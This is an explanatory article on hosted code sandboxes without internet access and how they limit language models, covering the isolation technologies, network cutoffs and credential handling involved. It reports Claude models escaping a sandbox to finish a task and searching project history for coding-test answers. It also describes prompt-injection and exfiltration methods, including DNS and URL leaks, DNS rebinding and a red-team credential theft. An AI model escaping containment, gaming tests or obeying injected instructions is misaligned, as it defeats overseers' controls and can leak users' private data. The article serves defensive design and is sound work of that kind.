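# Code sandboxes without internet access as a limit on what language models can do

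## What is a code sandbox, and how does it limit a language model?

A code sandbox is a computing environment that runs the code a language model writes and isolates it from the provider's other systems and from other users. Since 2023, AI companies have added sandboxes to their chat assistants so that a model can calculate, analyse files and draw charts instead of only describing how. The best-known example is the code interpreter in ChatGPT, which OpenAI announced in March 2023. Its sandbox was hosted, meaning that it ran on OpenAI's servers rather than the user's machine, and it had no internet access. Providers have since loosened these restrictions in several products, though some sandboxes remain as closed as the first.

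The missing connection matters because a language model by itself can only take in text, and often images, and produce text. OpenAI's *ChatGPT plugins* (2023), the post that introduced the code interpreter, described language models as able only to "emit text", and said that another process has to carry out any instructions the text contains. If a model writes a program to wipe a hard disk, the program does nothing until other software runs it. What a model can do therefore depends on the software around it, the machine where that software runs the model's code, and what that machine connects to.

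### How a request passes through the sandbox

The tool layer is the provider's software that passes the model's code into the sandbox and returns the results to the model. Along with the conversation, the model receives a text description of each available tool and the required format for requests to it. *How tool use works*, by Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, calls this arrangement a contract under which the model "never runs anything on its own". The model writes a structured request containing a tool's name and arguments. The developer's or Anthropic's software then performs the operation and adds the result to the conversation for the model to read. OpenAI's *Function calling* gives the example of a weather lookup in which the developer's program returns a temperature of 25 degrees and the model uses it to write a sentence about Paris.

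Suppose a shop manager uploads a table of two years' sales and asks which region grew fastest. The tool layer copies the file into the sandbox. The model writes a few lines of Python to load the table, add up the amounts by region and year, and compare the totals. The tool layer runs the code, which fails because the amounts contain thousands separators. Python treats "1,204.50" as text and cannot convert it to a number. The tool layer sends the error message back to the model, which writes a second version that removes the commas. This version prints the totals, and the model uses them to answer the manager.

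The model learns about all this only through what the tool layer returns. Anthropic's *Code execution tool* documents a hosted sandbox that still had no internet access in September 2026. Each command run there returns whatever the program printed, any error messages, and a code number that is zero on success. If the manager also wants a chart, the program has to save it in a particular output folder, because the tool layer returns only the files at the top level of that folder. The model does not see the list of returned files, so Anthropic suggests having the command print the folder's contents as confirmation.

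The exchange can continue past two rounds. According to OpenAI's *Code Interpreter* documentation for developers, a model whose code fails can keep rewriting and rerunning it until it succeeds. On Anthropic's servers, a single request may set off several runs before a reply comes back, up to a maximum number of rounds. The manager may therefore receive the final result of a series of programs that no person read before they ran.

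Providers differ in how long they keep a sandbox's files. A provider erases an ephemeral workspace, or file area, when a session ends, and keeps a persistent one for later sessions. Actual products fall between the two. OpenAI discards the data in a container, its word for one running copy of the sandbox, after 20 minutes without use. Anthropic starts a new container for each request by default, but lets a developer return to an old one for up to 30 days.

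### Action space and channels

A model can write an unlimited number of programs. In the sandbox where it added up the sales, it could also write a chess engine or a computer virus, so a list of forbidden programs would never be complete. It is easier to reason about the action space, which is the set of effects a system can have on anything outside itself. Two programs with completely different code have the same effect if they print the same total, and a virus that runs in a sealed machine and is deleted with it has almost no effect.

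A channel is any path by which data or effects pass into or out of the sandbox, including the results that the user sees. The outward channels of a hosted sandbox include the text that a program prints and the files that the tool layer returns. The use of computing resources also counts, since a program that never stops ties up a processor that the provider could have given to someone else. For that reason, Anthropic caps its sandbox at one processor, 5 GiB of memory and 5 GiB of disk, with a time limit on each run, while OpenAI offers 1 GB of memory by default and up to 64 GB at a higher price. A sandbox may also have a network connection.

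| What the program attempts | Without a network | With a network |
|---|---|---|
| Add up sales by region and print the totals | Works | Works |
| Return a chart or a corrected copy of the table | Works | Works |
| Delete the uploaded table | Destroys the sandbox's copy; the manager's original survives | The same, unless the program has a password for the place where the original sits |
| Fetch exchange rates to convert foreign sales | Fails; the manager has to upload them | Works |
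| Email the chart to the regional heads | Fails; the manager can download and send it | Works if the program has access to a mail account |
| Send the customers' names to a stranger's server | Fails | Works |

The text and files that a sandboxed model returns go to the person who asked for them. With a network connection, the model could also reach any machine that accepts its requests, including machines that can transfer money, publish web pages or start other computers. This is why discussions of what a sandboxed model can do focus on network access.

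Network isolation is a design that prevents code in the sandbox from opening connections to the internet. A sandbox is closed if it is designed to give its code no outbound network access, partly open if the code can reach only selected destinations, and open if the code has general internet access. Partial access commonly relies on an allowlist, which names the only network destinations the code may reach, and a proxy, a server that all permitted traffic must pass through and that can refuse connections. One useful destination to permit is a package mirror, a provider-run copy of public software libraries that lets code install them without reaching the public internet.

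Designers of such a sandbox can easily overlook DNS, the service that translates internet names into numerical addresses. A program can encode data in a name and then look up that name. If the sandbox lets lookups out, the data leaves with them, even if the program never connects to the address.

The whole system may also allow the model more actions than the sandbox does. The same tool layer can offer a web search or a connector, which is a link to an outside service such as email or file storage. A model that cannot email the chart from inside a closed sandbox may still send it through a connector, because that request never enters the sandbox. The limit also depends on where the model's commands run. Anthropic publishes a command-line tool that runs on the developer's own machine, where the same model's commands can do whatever that machine permits.

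People can also extend a model's action space by acting on what it tells them. *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, OpenAI's December 2023 white paper, gives the example of an AI agent that may send email but may not take some other action, so it emails a person and persuades them to take it. As a partial remedy, the paper recommends strong network controls that leave only monitored channels to the outside world. In a closed sandbox with no connectors, the model can reach only the user. This leaves it far fewer ways to act through people, but a wrong total can still lead the manager to close the wrong shop.

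### Four sources of harm

Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* (2026) sorts the risks of the company's products into three groups: malicious or careless misuse by the user, misbehaviour by the model, and attacks from outside. Carelessness is worth separating from malice because nobody intends the harm, and testing and backups do much to limit it. Among attacks from outside, prompt injection matters most for a model that reads other people's files. This gives four sources of harm: accident, deliberate misuse, prompt injection and misbehaviour by the model.

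In the sales example, the model might accidentally write a script that overwrites the amounts column with zeros. In a sandbox, the script damages only a copy of the data. A user might also misuse the model by asking for a program that floods a competitor's website with traffic. A sandbox without internet access keeps the program from reaching the site, but the user can still read the code and run it elsewhere.

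In a prompt injection, a model reads instructions hidden in a file, web page or message and follows them as if its user had given them. The instructions come from a third party, neither the user nor the AI, as OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* explains. David C's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, which the UK's National Cyber Security Centre published in December 2025, gives the example of a job applicant who hides a line in a CV telling the recruiter's model to approve the application. In the sales table, a hidden line could sit thousands of rows down in a comments column and tell the model to collect the customers' names and send them to a web address. If the model complies and has a connection, it sends private data to someone who should not have it, which is called exfiltration.

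The weakness comes from how language models process text. A database engine handles instructions and data differently, and programmers can enforce that separation. David C explains that a language model only predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from all the text so far, whoever wrote it. Developers can make a successful attack less likely by training the model to give more weight to its user's instructions and by marking outside text as data. David C doubts that anyone will eliminate the problem, and advises designers to assume that an attacker can use any tool the model can use.

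Misbehaviour by the model is a harmful action that no one asked for. If the figures for March were missing, a model might write code that searches for a password to the company's database. Unlike in an accident, the code does what the model wrote it to do. Anthropic reports that Claude models have escaped a sandbox to complete a task and have searched a project's history for the answers to a coding test. It adds that more capable models make fewer plain mistakes but are better at finding ways around restrictions, including ones nobody thought to write down.

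### Enforced limits and instructed limits

A provider that wants to keep the customers' names from leaving can train the model never to send private data, or tell it not to in its instructions. The provider can also run the model's code on a machine with no network connection. The training and the instruction are instructed limits, which change what the model is likely to write. The missing connection is an enforced limit, which restricts what the code can do when it runs, whatever the model wrote.

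Limits imposed by instruction sometimes fail. On a benchmark from the security company Gray Swan, Anthropic reports that prompt injection against its model Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded in roughly 0.1 percent of single attempts, and 5 to 6 percent of the time when the attacker could adapt over 100 attempts. A classifier that screens the actions of its coding assistant, Claude Code, stops about 83 percent of what the company calls overeager behaviour. These are Anthropic's figures for its own products, and real attackers may succeed more often than those in a benchmark. Even at a 0.1 percent success rate, a malicious line read in ten thousand sessions would succeed about ten times. If a sandbox has no route to the internet, every attempt to connect fails for that same reason.

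In an exercise inside Anthropic in February 2026, the instructed limit gave almost no protection. A researcher tricked an employee into pasting a prompt into Claude Code, which runs on the user's own machine. Among ordinary setup steps, the prompt told the model to read the employee's cloud credentials and send them to an outside address. The model did so in 24 of 25 trials. Because the instructions came from the user, training the model to distrust third parties did not help. Anthropic concluded that only the environment could have stopped the theft, by blocking outgoing traffic or restricting file access so that the credentials were out of reach. David C likewise tells designers to rely on deterministic safeguards, meaning ordinary software whose restrictions do not depend on the model's judgement.

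Requiring a person's approval for each risky step falls somewhere in between. Software makes the model wait for an answer, but the protection depends on how carefully the person checks each request, and users of Claude Code approved roughly 93 percent of the requests they saw.

An enforced limit can also fail if the software has a bug or its designers overlooked a channel. Anthropic found that the standard isolation components in its products worked but a proxy it had written itself failed, and *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems* warned in 2023 that existing sandboxes might not contain highly capable agents. Blocking the connection also stops the manager's exchange rates from coming in along with the customers' names going out, whereas a well-trained model would usually fetch the rates and withhold the names.

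## What did the first hosted code tools allow and forbid?

OpenAI accepted that drawback when it designed ChatGPT's code interpreter. On 23 March 2023 the company announced plugins, add-ons that let ChatGPT use other software. Companies such as Expedia, Instacart and Zapier built most of the first ones. OpenAI ran two itself, the offline code interpreter and a web browser that could read pages but not submit forms.

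### The interpreter of March 2023

OpenAI gave the model a working Python interpreter behind a firewall and some temporary disk space. A session lasted as long as the chat, up to a time limit, and code could use the results of earlier runs. After loading the shop manager's sales table, for example, the model could chart the data three questions later without reloading it. The manager could upload files to the session and download the results. OpenAI also capped each session's computing resources, but gave no figures.

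Based on its first user studies, OpenAI recommended the tool for solving mathematical problems, analysing and charting data, and converting files between formats. None of these tasks needs the internet once the user has supplied the file, so the lack of a connection did little to limit the uses OpenAI had in mind.

When OpenAI connected a model to an interpreter, its main concern was that the code might have "unintended side-effects in the real world". That wording suggests accidents, but the company was also considering deliberate attacks. Its red teamers, people who attack a system to find its weaknesses, had examined plugins in general and found that, without safeguards, they could carry out prompt injection, send fraudulent email and get around safety restrictions. A Python program with internet access could do much the same without a plugin, since sending an email takes only a few lines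 of code.

OpenAI acknowledged that disabling internet access made the sandbox less useful, but called this "the right initial tradeoff". It did not say what would have to change before it reconsidered. In the meantime, the model was to reach the outside world through third-party plugins. Unlike a program with an open connection, a plugin limits the model to a list of operations, which the developer publishes with a description of each. The user decides which plugins to switch on.

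The next day, the AI researcher known online as davidad (2023) pointed out an apparent contradiction. OpenAI had cut off the interpreter for safety, but it had also partnered with Zapier, a service that links web applications, so that the model could execute over 50,000 actions across 5,000 apps. This was a fair criticism of the whole system, because a user with the Zapier plugin could have ChatGPT act on outside accounts while OpenAI kept the interpreter offline to avoid real-world effects. It does not show that the firewall was pointless, because a request to Zapier has to name an operation that Zapier offers, and Zapier's software can refuse it. But those operations still gave the model a wide range of actions, which isolating the interpreter did not restrict.

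### A browser that could only read

The browsing plugin searched the web through Microsoft's Bing and opened pages as text. OpenAI limited it to GET requests, which browsers use to fetch pages. Orders and bookings normally require another kind of request, usually POST, which sends the server data to act on. The model could therefore look up train times but not buy a ticket. OpenAI left out such "transactional" operations because they gave more openings for security and safety problems.

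OpenAI noted that limiting the browser to GET requests reduced some risks without eliminating them. One reason is that the address in a GET request can carry data, as a DNS lookup can. If a model requests a page whose address ends in a customer's name, whoever runs that server receives the name. The browser is read-only in that it doesn't fill in forms, but every request still sends information out.

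Several of the browser's other rules protected websites more than users. It followed robots.txt, a file that lists the pages a site's owner wants automated visitors to avoid, and OpenAI limited how fast it could send requests. ChatGPT also displayed the sites it had visited and cited them in its answers. The browser ran in a service separate from the rest of OpenAI's systems.

OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* describe these two tools as separate experimental models, one that could browse and one that could use Python and handle uploaded files. A manager who wanted to convert foreign sales at the day's exchange rates could look up the rates in a browsing chat and then paste them into a chat with the interpreter. This was a nuisance, and users soon asked OpenAI to let the interpreter work with plugins.

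The split also had a security benefit. Hidden instructions in a web page could reach the browsing model, but that model had no uploaded sales table to leak. If the sales table itself contained hidden instructions, they could reach the interpreter, which had no connection for sending out the customers' names. The protection was incomplete because a browsing chat still contained whatever the user had typed into it.

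### The release of July 2023

OpenAI first gave plugins to a small group from a waiting list. According to its release notes, browsing and third-party plugins began reaching subscribers to ChatGPT Plus, the paid plan, on 12 May, and the interpreter followed on 6 July. OpenAI had switched browsing off on 3 July because the browser sometimes displayed content in ways the company did not want, for example by reproducing the full text of a page when a user asked for it. Browsing returned on 27 September, so for about twelve weeks subscribers had the closed sandbox without OpenAI's browser.

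The plan cost $20 a month. Pastis (2023) reported in *Wharton professor says ‘things that took me weeks to master in my PhD’ take ‘seconds’* that Ethan Mollick, a business professor and early user, thought the interpreter might be the most useful AI application so far. Latent Space's *Code Interpreter == GPT 4.5*, an essay and podcast for software engineers from the same week, put the number of subscribers at about two million and gave specifications missing from OpenAI's announcement. The sandbox accepted and returned files of up to 100 MB and came with more than 330 libraries, including pandas for tables, Matplotlib for charts, and PyTorch and TensorFlow for machine learning. The amount of memory was still unclear, and the podcast's guests tried to work it out.

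The sandbox could not download anything, so the model started with only these libraries, but users could add more. In April 2023, when only testers had the tool, the software developer Simon Willison described how he did this in *Expanding ChatGPT Code Interpreter with Python packages, Deno and Lua*. He downloaded Python packages to his own computer and uploaded them to the chat, and ChatGPT installed them for the rest of the session. If a package depended on others that were missing, he had to upload those too.

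He then did the same with whole programming languages. He uploaded Deno, a program that runs JavaScript, and the model unpacked and used it. To add Lua, he first had the model find out which version of Linux the sandbox used, then got a matching copy of Lua on his laptop. The sandbox stayed isolated from the network throughout, and Willison uploaded the software himself.

Willison told Latent Space that by July uploading packages no longer seemed to work. In an update to his earlier notes, he added that ChatGPT often said it could not run uploaded programs but would run them if the user persisted. In those cases the sandbox allowed the program, and the only obstacle was the model's initial refusal, a weak limit that came from its instructions.

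A firewall, rather than the tool's instructions to the model, enforced the ban on internet access. The warning in the instructions only saved the model a wasted attempt. BytefishMedium, a user of the code-sharing site GitHub, posted an unofficial copy of the instructions, last active in February 2024. They stated that internet access was disabled and that the model should not attempt web requests because they would fail. They also gave a time limit of 60 seconds for each run.

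OpenAI had renamed the tool Advanced Data Analysis by 28 August 2023 but kept the basic restriction. As of June 2026, OpenAI's *Data analysis with ChatGPT* still told users that the Python environment could not make external web requests and that they should upload outside data or connect a source first. But the sandbox is no longer entirely closed. In *What we learned today about this ChatGPT “container” environment*, Willison (2026) found that code could install packages through OpenAI's internal proxies.

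### Other closed designs

In June 2023, within months of OpenAI, Google announced that Bard, its chatbot at the time, would run code to answer some questions. Bard handled small tasks such as adding numbers or reversing a string of letters, but it failed when Latent Space tried Google's advertised example a month later. Google later offered developers a fuller tool with its Gemini models.

Anthropic released an analysis tool for its Claude chatbot on 24 October 2024 (SiliconANGLE, *Anthropic introduces a new feature that lets it write data analysis with JavaScript*, 2024). In May 2025 it added a separate code execution tool for developers who build on its models. The French company Mistral has also offered a closed sandbox (Mistral, *Code Interpreter*).

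| Tool | Network access | Languages | Memory | Disk | Preinstalled libraries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT code interpreter, July 2023 | None | Python | Capped, no official figure | Temporary; files up to 100 MB | Over 330, including pandas, Matplotlib and PyTorch |
| Anthropic analysis tool, October 2024 | Not specified | JavaScript | Depends on the user's browser | Not specified | Not specified |
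| Google Gemini code execution, September 2026 | "Isolated" | Python | Not specified | Not specified | NumPy, pandas, Matplotlib and others |
| Anthropic code execution for developers, November 2026 | None | Python, Bash | 5 GiB | 5 GiB | pandas, SciPy, scikit-learn, Matplotlib and others |
| Mistral Code Interpreter, now a legacy feature | None | Python, TypeScript | Not specified | Not specified | pandas, NumPy, Matplotlib |

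Anthropic is the most explicit about the network. Its documentation of November 2026 describes internet access as "completely disabled for security" and rules out all outbound requests. Google's wording is looser. Its page for users of Firebase, Google's platform for app developers, is also called *Code execution* and describes a "fixed, isolated environment". A sandbox can be isolated from the provider's other systems and still have a route to the internet, so that phrase doesn't guarantee to developers that outgoing traffic is blocked.

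Google has been more specific about other limits. Gemini can write code in other languages but can run only Python, according to Google's *Code execution*. Google's *Gemini 2.0 Deep Dive* gives a limit of 30 seconds per run and five runs before the user has to prompt the model again. Google Cloud's *Code execution* says developers cannot install their own libraries. For one version of the tool, a 2025 copy of Google Cloud's *Execute code with the Gemini API* lists no support for reading or writing files. With that version, the shop manager would have had to paste the sales table into the prompt as text.

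Unlike the hosted tools, Anthropic's analysis tool ran JavaScript in the user's own browser, as Willison described, so Anthropic did not need a server to run the code. The browser confined the code with the same barriers it places around any web page's scripts. The design also limited what the tool could produce. In November 2025, Anthropic added a note to *Introducing the analysis tool in Claude.ai* announcing a replacement that could also produce downloadable spreadsheets and reports. The replacement runs on Anthropic's servers, in a container much like OpenAI's.

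Anthropic expanded its tool for developers while keeping internet access disabled. The first version, released in May 2025, ran only Python. In August 2025, Anthropic added file editing and Bash, the command language of Linux, which lets the model run other programs. The documentation listed 1 GiB of memory in October 2025 and 5 GiB a year later.

In October 2025, Anthropic's documentation was unclear about software installation. It listed "package management" among the uses of Bash and suggested that developers ask Claude to install packages, but the same page ruled out any outbound request. According to the current documentation, only the preinstalled libraries are available.

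Some of these products also still separate reading the web from running code. Mistral's interpreter cannot fetch a file from a web address, so Mistral advises users either to upload the file or to turn on web search and have the assistant fetch the data before it runs any code. With web search on, the tool layer passes the data from one tool to the other, which ChatGPT users did by hand in 2023.

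When a developer uses the current versions of Anthropic's web search tool, Claude filters the results with code inside the sandbox before reading them. Since a version dated January 2026, code in the sandbox can also call other tools that the developer has provided. The sandbox still opens no connection of its own, but text from strangers' web pages now enters it, and a program inside can act outside it through those tools.

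## How is a sandbox cut off from the network?

The machine that runs a sandbox, called the host, needs a network connection so that the provider can send it code and collect the results. To cut off the code inside the sandbox, the provider has to stop it from taking over the host and deny the sandbox any connection to the internet. The provider also has to ensure that the tool layer, which passes code in and results out, doesn't give the code another route to the outside.

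### Separating the code from the host

To open a file or send data, a program makes a system call, which is a request to the kernel, the core of the operating system. The kernel controls the whole machine, so code that exploits a bug in the host's kernel can take over the host and use its network connection. Containers, gVisor and virtual machines are the usual ways to build a sandbox, and they differ mainly in how much of the host's kernel the code can reach.

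An ordinary Linux container shares the host's kernel. The kernel shows the container only its own files, processes and network devices, limits its use of the processor and memory, and can refuse system calls that the program should not need. In *Firecracker*, a paper from Amazon Web Services (AWS), Agache, Brooker and colleagues (2020) call this filtering of system calls the most important of the barriers. They report that a trivial Linux program needs 15 different system calls while a typical Ubuntu Linux installation needs 224, so blocking more calls protects more of the kernel but breaks more software. This tradeoff is especially difficult for the provider of a code interpreter, who can't know in advance what code the model will write.

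Even a permitted system call can trigger a bug in the kernel. gVisor's *Security Model* gives the example of Dirty Cow, a flaw in Linux that a program could exploit by opening a particular file and running several threads. This gave the attacker control of part of the system's memory. A container on an affected host is exposed to the flaw because it shares the host's kernel.

gVisor, Google's open-source sandbox, puts a second kernel between the code and the host. This kernel, the Sentry, runs in user space, the unprivileged part of the system where applications run. If a sandboxed program asks for its own process number, the Sentry looks it up in its own table and answers, and the request never reaches the host. Some requests do need the host's help, such as reading a file stored there. The Sentry then makes a system call of its own from a restricted list, and never passes on the program's.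 To break out, an attacker would have to exploit both the Sentry and the host's kernel, which share no code. The price is compatibility and sometimes speed: gVisor's developers have to rewrite each Linux feature, and programs can't use the ones they have left out.

A virtual machine gives the sandboxed code its own complete kernel and virtual hardware, and the processor helps enforce the isolation. Code that takes over that kernel is still inside the sandbox. To escape, it could then attack the virtual machine monitor, the program on the host that imitates devices such as a disk and a network card. QEMU, a popular monitor, has more than 1.4 million lines of code that could contain exploitable bugs. Firecracker has about 50,000 lines and imitates only a few devices. AWS wrote it for Lambda, a service that runs customers' short programs on shared servers. A wrapper also limits Firecracker to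 24 system calls, which restricts what code could do after breaking into it.

Virtual machines used to be much larger and slower than containers, typically taking seconds to start. Agache and colleagues report that Firecracker starts running the customer's code in under 125 milliseconds and adds about 3 MB of memory per machine, compared with 131 MB for QEMU. Disk access was still slow in their tests, at around 13,000 small reads a second on hardware capable of 340,000. The developers took these measurements themselves in 2020 and expected to improve the disk figures. AWS also keeps some machines started in advance, because 125 milliseconds was too long for some Lambda requests. The delay matters much less for a chat assistant that spends several seconds writing code.

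For running code from strangers, gVisor and small virtual machines are both safer than a plain container. Before Firecracker, AWS trusted containers to separate one customer's programs from each other, but put different customers in different virtual machines. It is less clear whether gVisor or a virtual machine is safer. gVisor's own documentation calls virtual machines "the gold standard of workload isolation", but also warns that virtualisation hardware alone does not make a system secure, because the code that imitates devices can have bugs.

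Neither design fully prevents side-channel attacks, in which one program infers another's data from clues such as timing on a shared processor. gVisor relies on the host for protection. AWS turns off a processor feature that lets two programs share a core at the same time, among other measures.

Anthropic chooses among these methods partly based on who uses the product. Code execution on claude.ai, its chat site, runs in gVisor on Anthropic's servers. Claude Code runs on a developer's machine, where Anthropic uses the operating system's own restrictions, Seatbelt on macOS and bubblewrap on Linux. These start quickly, but the sandboxed code still shares the machine's kernel. Claude Cowork, a desktop assistant for office work, runs code in a full virtual machine because Anthropic does not expect its users to judge whether a command is safe. That isolation also unintentionally prevented companies'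 security software from monitoring activity inside the virtual machine.

### Three ways to close the connection

A sandbox can be strongly separated from its host and still have network access. Code in a gVisor sandbox, for example, can normally make connections, and gVisor's *Networking Guide* describes the virtual network devices that carry the traffic. The provider has to remove that access separately, and the available methods fail in different ways.

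The simplest method is to give the sandbox no network interface, the real or virtual device through which a computer sends traffic. Docker's *None network driver* describes how to do this in Docker, a container program. It leaves only the loopback device, which lets programs inside the container communicate with one another. This method needs no rules about outside destinations, which could be written incorrectly, so it depends mainly on the sandbox's separation from the host. However, the tool layer needs another way to send code in and get results out. AWS could not simply remove the interface from Lambda, for example, because Lambda passes code and results over a network connection between the host and the virtual machine.

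A firewall leaves the sandbox's network interface in place and uses software to block outbound traffic. OpenAI described its 2023 code interpreter this way. The protection depends on rules that cover every kind of traffic, and a small change can undo it. Microsoft documents a sandbox that can run with no network card, restricted access or full access, and changing one setting switches it from restricted to full access.

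If the firewall runs inside the sandbox, code that gains administrator rights there may be able to change the firewall's rules. Two of the six main isolation mechanisms in Cowork's virtual machine operate outside the machine's kernel and would survive such a takeover. Anthropic deliberately kept the other four minimal.

The provider can also block direct connections and leave a proxy as the only exit. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) describes this design for Claude Code. Commands can reach the internet only through a socket (a local connection point) that leads to a proxy outside the sandbox. The proxy checks the name of each requested site and prompts the user about new sites. The restriction also applies to any programs a command starts.

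A proxy can filter traffic by site name, which allows finer control than a basic firewall that filters by numerical address. But the proxy is connected to the network and accepts input from untrusted code, so a bug in it can expose the network. The sandbox is fully cut off only while the proxy permits no destinations.

A proxy restricts very little unless it is the only exit, because a program can ignore it and connect directly. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* explains this for Codex, the company's coding assistant, when it runs on a user's machine. Network access is off by default, and turning on only the proxy leaves it off. If the user turns on network access without the proxy, commands get unrestricted access.

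Cutting code off from the network also depends on which files it can reach. Anthropic argues that without restrictions on files, a compromised model could escape the sandbox and regain network access. For instance, it might change a settings file that an unrestricted program later uses. Codex makes its own settings folder read-only for this kind of sandbox. Some sockets also appear as files, and code can use them to reach other programs on the machine that may have network access. Codex's proxy blocks these sockets unless the user lists them.

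### Supporting services

A provider has to handle DNS lookups separately because software outside the sandbox usually completes them. The sandbox sends a lookup to a nearby DNS server, which may forward it to other servers on the internet. In Microsoft's sandbox, the virtual network gives the code one address for the host and another for a DNS server. A provider could block every connection to websites and still answer lookups, which can carry data out. It can instead turn lookups off, answer them only for approved names, or have the proxy check each name before looking it up.

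DNS answers can also be used to get around a proxy's checks. In DNS rebinding, an attacker who controls a name returns a harmless public address when the proxy checks it and a private one when the connection opens, which could let code reach a machine on the company's internal network. Codex blocks names that lead to private addresses, even names the user has allowed, and names whose lookup fails. OpenAI says these checks reduce the risk of rebinding but don't eliminate it, and recommends further controls at a lower level of the network if hostile DNS is a concern. Operators have to make similar decisions about package mirrors and other internal services, since the code can contact those machines too.

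### A request for a web page

Suppose the shop manager wants the sales figures in euros, and the model writes a program to fetch the exchange rates from a web page. On a connected computer, the program would look up the site's address, open a connection to it and request the page.

In a sandbox without a network interface, a program that tries to reach a website fails when it looks up the site's name, because it has no route to a DNS server. If the model rewrites the program to use the site's numerical address, the kernel reports that the network is unreachable. No traffic leaves the sandbox in either case.

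If a firewall's rules permit DNS lookups, the program gets the site's address and tries to connect, but the firewall blocks the attempt. The firewall may reject the connection immediately or silently drop the traffic, in which case the program waits until it times out. The website receives nothing, but an outside DNS server may have received the site's name.

With a proxy, the program requests a connection to a site by name. If the name is not on the proxy's list of allowed sites, the proxy refuses before contacting the site. Claude Code may instead prompt the user, and the proxy opens the connection if the user agrees. If the program tries to connect without the proxy, it has no route, just as in a sandbox without a network interface.

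The tool layer returns the error to the model in all three designs. Users can't infer much from the error message alone about which design the provider chose, and the documentation often doesn't specify the design. Willison complained in May 2026 that sandbox makers rarely document their products thoroughly enough for him to know how far to trust them.

| Product | Separation from the host | Network |
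|---|---|---|
| Claude.ai code execution | gVisor | Method not specified |
| Anthropic code execution for developers | Container, technology not named | None; method not specified |
| Claude Code on the user's machine | Seatbelt or bubblewrap | Proxy outside the sandbox |
| Claude Cowork | Virtual machine, using Apple's or Microsoft's virtualisation software | Proxy with an allowlist |
| OpenAI Code Interpreter for developers | "Fully sandboxed virtual machine", technology not named | None by default; method not specified |
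| Codex on the user's machine | Seatbelt on macOS; bubblewrap and a system-call filter on Linux | Off by default; optional proxy |

### Why the tool layer stays connected

The tool layer stays connected when the sandbox's network is closed. It still has to send code to the sandbox, receive the results, and communicate with the model and the provider's other systems. An attacker who controls the code can try to attack the tool layer through those results.

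Lambda has the same arrangement, without a language model. A small program inside each virtual machine receives work from a manager on the host and sends back the output. The manager also communicates with the systems that serve every other customer. Agache and colleagues therefore treat the protocol between the two programs as a security boundary, and all components outside the virtual machine treat the code inside as untrusted. An AI provider has a similar reason to check the size and format of whatever a sandbox returns.

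The tool layer can also have too much control. In Claude Code, a process outside the sandbox controls whether the restrictions apply to each command. Anthropic warns that a persuasive injected prompt or a careless approval can get that process to run a command unrestricted. Anthropic first put Cowork's equivalent software inside the virtual machine, where no outside process could grant an exception. But if the virtual machine failed to start, Cowork could not even report the problem to the user. Anthropic then moved the software outside and judged the loss of security minimal, because the virtual machine still limits the code's access to files and the network.

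### Keeping credentials outside

Code can read any password or access key in its sandbox, including those in environment variables, settings where programs often keep such secrets. Without a network, the code cannot send a key directly to a stranger, but it can print the key. The tool layer then returns the key to the model, which might put it in a reply or pass it to a connector. Keeping credentials out of the sandbox prevents this kind of theft, whether a user, an attacker or the model causes it.

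It is difficult to let sandboxed code use an account without giving it the account's credential. The web version of Claude Code, which according to InfoQ runs in a virtual machine that Anthropic manages, needs to send changes to developers' projects on GitHub. Its sandbox holds a limited credential that works only with a proxy run by Anthropic. The proxy checks the request, for example to confirm that the code is changing only the permitted branch, or working copy, of the project. It then attaches the real credential and forwards the request.

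OpenAI's *Shell* describes a similar method for hosted sandboxes whose developers have allowed some network access. The code has only a placeholder, such as "$API_KEY". A separate program replaces it with the real key only in requests to approved destinations, so if malicious code sends the placeholder elsewhere, the recipient doesn't get the key.

These methods stop code from copying a key, but the code can still use whatever access the proxy permits. A compromised program could, for instance, send harmful changes to the permitted branch. The protection therefore also depends on narrow permissions. For example, OpenAI gives self-hosted sandboxes a key that their code can read, but the key only lets them connect to OpenAI's service.

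In the hosted version of Codex, the sandbox can use the network and the developer's secrets during setup to install software. Before the model starts work, OpenAI removes the secrets and, by default, cuts off the network. The model can still use the installed software, but it cannot read the secrets unless a setup program saved a copy in a file.

### What resource limits add

Limits on processor use, memory and running time help keep one sandbox from slowing others or crashing the host, but they do not cut off network access. gVisor relies on the host's kernel to enforce these limits. Firecracker also limits how much data and how many requests each virtual machine can send through its disk and network devices. It enforces these limits outside the virtual machine because AWS does not trust the code inside to stay within them.

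A time limit also ends programs that would otherwise keep running after the model has finished with them, but it may not limit the total length of a calculation. Anthropic offers developers a mode in which the model runs Python in successive blocks, each limited to 90 seconds. The container keeps its variables between blocks, so a program can split a long calculation across several blocks and continue where it stopped.

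## How much can a model do with code but no internet?

A language model in a sandbox without internet access can still use a processor, memory, preinstalled libraries and any files the user uploads. Many problems in mathematics, data analysis and programming need nothing more. Since 2022, researchers have measured the benefit by giving models the same questions with and without the ability to run code. The gains are often large, but they depend on the task and on how well the model uses the tool.

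### What an interpreter adds

A model that does a long calculation in prose can make a mistake at every step. *Program of Thoughts Prompting* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of 50 additions in a row. If the model gets each one right 90 percent of the time, the chance of getting all 50 right is 0.9 to the power of 50, or about half a percent. Python can do the same additions in a short loop without mistakes. But the total will still be wrong if the model writes code for the wrong calculation, for example by counting refunds as sales.

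A program can also check every possible answer. Suppose the shop manager has $10,000 for new stock and 20 products to choose from, each with a cost and an expected profit. Each product is either in the order or out of it, so there are 2^20, or 1,048,576, possible orders. A program can add up the cost of each order, discard those over $10,000 and keep the one with the highest expected profit. This takes about a dozen lines of Python and a few seconds, well within the limits of 30 to 90 seconds per run set by providers.

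The same search would take about 31 million tokens in prose, at 30 tokens per order. *Understanding Tool-Integrated Reasoning* (Lin and Xu, 2025) allowed the models in its experiments 16,384 tokens per answer, enough for about 546 orders. The model could take a shortcut, such as choosing the products with the best return until the money runs out, but this can miss the best order. Say product A costs $6,000 and earns $1,800, while B and C cost $5,000 each and earn $1,400 each. A model using the shortcut would pick A, which has the highest return, and have too little money left for B or C. Together, B and C would have earned $2,800.

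Lin and Xu generalise from cases like this. A loop takes the same few tokens to write whether it runs ten times or ten million times, but working through the steps in prose takes more tokens with each step. For any limit on tokens, some problems are therefore too long to work through in prose but short enough to state as a program. The argument leaves out running time, which still grows with the number of steps. With 40 products there would be about 1.1 trillion possible orders, and a program that checked a million a second would need almost 13 days, so the model would have to find a better algorithm.

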